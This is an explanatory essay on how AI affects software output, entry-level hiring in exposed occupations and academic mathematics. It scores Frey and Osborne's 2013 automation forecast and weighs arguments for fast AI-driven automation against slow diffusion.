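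Suppose coding takes a share c of the time needed to produce a release, AI makes coding s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − c) + c / s

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a software team spends 40% of its time on each release coding, and AI makes the coding three times as fast. Each release then takes 0.60 + 0.40 / 3, or about 0.73, of the original time, so the team can produce about 36% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could produce only 67% more, because it would still have to decide what to build, test it, fix security problems and get approval.

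Some of the extra code may also go into larger releases, or into unfinished experiments, which now take little effort to start. People have limited time to use new apps, so twice as many apps won't necessarily be twice as useful.

These limits could all be temporary. The company that He and colleagues studied worked around its review problem within months, though its developers now know their code less thoroughly. If AI also becomes good at testing and planning, c rises, which raises the possible gain.

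### Who gets hired

When workers produce more, an employer can sell more or hire fewer people. To find out which is happening, economists usually compare occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. These comparisons are hard to interpret because other changes around the time of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could also have hurt programmers more than plumbers. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, technology companies were correcting for overhiring during the pandemic, and remote work had made it easier to move office jobs abroad.

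Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month from the company ADP. They found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by about 4% since November 2022, compared with 6% overall. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

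0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

so employment in the exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. There was no similar gap among experienced workers, and most of the difference came from less hiring rather than from people losing their jobs.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that AI has removed almost a fifth of the more exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer also counts twice, by lowering employment in the more exposed group and raising it in the other.

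Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology companies and computer occupations, where over-hiring had been worst, and when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Analyses that considered remote work and outsourcing gave broadly similar results. The researchers also compared workers within the same company in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole company. The gap pointed in the same direction, although those estimates were more sensitive to how the researchers prepared the data.

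Other checks were less reassuring. The gap shrank when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for education, perhaps because AI affects graduates' jobs most or because something else was hurting graduates. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The sample includes only companies that survived the whole period, and few of them are very small. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

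Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed. They were responding to an earlier version of the study, with data up to September 2025. The widening has continued since then, which makes a one-off shock from interest rates less convincing as an explanation. It is still possible, because companies may be slow to resume hiring.

The age pattern is the best reason to suspect AI. Junior staff do much of the routine work that a language model can do from written instructions, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. Employment also fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it as a helper. But young people usually suffer first in a slowdown, since leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone.

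Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite US government records that show consistent patterns by age and industry.

A general slump can't fully explain the gap in ADP's records, because young people's employment grew in jobs less exposed to AI. Comparing occupations is less useful for separating the effects of AI from those of offshoring, since the office jobs that AI can do are often also the easiest to move abroad.

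AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, but nobody can yet say by how much. There is little evidence that it has already replaced large numbers of experienced workers.

### Mathematicians

If AI's ability directly determined employment, mathematicians should be among the first to see an effect on their jobs, since AI went from helping with exercises to proving the Riemann hypothesis in a few years. That proof came only in November 2026, so employment figures can't yet show any effect of it.

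Universities hire mathematicians to teach calculus to engineers as well as to prove theorems, and the number of posts depends heavily on student numbers and public money. Departments could keep hiring for years after AI had overtaken their staff at research. They could also stop quickly if research grants disappeared, or if students no longer wanted to spend years on a problem that a machine might soon solve. Academic hiring over the next two or three years will be a good test of how closely jobs follow AI's ability to do the work.

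### Scoring an earlier forecast

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University tried to predict which occupations were most at risk of automation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a program to extend the labels to 702 occupations, using official ratings of how much each job requires qualities such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. Occupations with more than a 70% probability of being automatable accounted for 47% of American employment. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs might be automated over "a decade or two".

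Many people took this to mean that almost half of all jobs would disappear. On that reading, the forecast has done very badly. American employers had about 136 million jobs in 2013, so a 47% loss would be about 64 million jobs. Instead, employers had added more than 20 million by 2025. The forecast's second decade runs until 2033, but employment would have to collapse for the prediction to come true.

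Frey and Osborne estimated what computers would be technically able to do, rather than how many jobs would be lost. They said that wages, regulation and public resistance would affect what happened in practice. Whether they ranked the occupations correctly is therefore a fairer test of their work than whether those jobs disappeared.

| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | What has happened since |
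|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | More than half of the jobs have gone |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | People still do nearly all the cooking |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | More jobs than in 2013 |
| Mathematicians | 5% | AI has proved some of the hardest conjectures |
| Developers of software applications | 4% | AI wrote about 90% of pull requests at the company in He's study |

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) correctly predicted that telemarketing would be easy to automate. But it also predicted that the need for originality would protect mathematicians and programmers, and much of the fastest progress has come in those fields. It expected robots to be able to do kitchen work soon, too. Moravec's argument that movement is harder for machines than reasoning would have been a better guide in both cases.

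Labelling whole occupations as automatable also hides how much tasks vary within them. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used workers' own reports of their tasks, and classed only 9% of jobs in 21 rich countries as highly automatable. Today's exposure scores also start from tasks, but people can still make the larger mistake of treating exposure as a forecast of job losses. The case of radiologists showed that exposure does not necessarily lead to job losses.

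### Fast automation or slow diffusion?

The case for fast automation is strongest if AI speeds up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself.

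Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how. Suppose that each step equal to a year of progress at the old pace doubles the speed of research. At twice the old speed, the next step takes six months. The one after takes three, then one and a half, and so on:

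6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

On these assumptions, any number of steps fits into a single year. But if each step needs twice as much research as the last, because the easy ideas are gone, every step takes six months and progress doesn't accelerate. The disagreement is largely about which assumption is closer to the truth.

Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

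Even very fast AI research would not automate other jobs by itself. The new systems would still have to be good at work that nobody can check automatically, and practice on checkable problems has so far transferred only partly to other tasks. Supporters of the fast view can reply that an AI that is better at research might find a better way to train for judgment, and that employers can adopt software without rebuilding their offices. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year.

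The fast view would look much weaker if AI agents took over a growing share of the research at the leading companies for another year or two while the pace of progress stayed at about twice the old rate. That would mean something else, such as computing power or the supply of good ideas, was limiting progress.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the creation of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but diffusion usually takes decades. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned factories around many small motors and trained people to work in them.

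Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. A developer can't discover every way a self-driving car might fail without putting cars on real roads, first a few and then more. Laws and professional rules slow adoption further, often for good reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more of their time directing and checking AI as it does more of the work. The crowded review queue in He's study fits that prediction, but the company's decision to let AI do most of the reviewing does not.

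Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The employment data so far also fit the view that AI will change work slowly, since experienced workers in exposed occupations have done about as well as their peers. But the spread of electric motors may be a poor guide to the pace. An AI system can help a company reorganise its work, whereas factory owners had to work out how to rearrange their machines without help from the motor. New companies, with no old layout to change, could also take customers from those that adapt slowly.

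Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if employment of experienced workers fell sharply in occupations exposed to AI within two or three years, in several countries, while their industries produced as much as before. A fall in entry-level hiring alone wouldn't be enough, because it could have too many other causes. The evidence would be even stronger if employment also fell in work such as auditing or medicine, where somebody has to take legal responsibility for mistakes.
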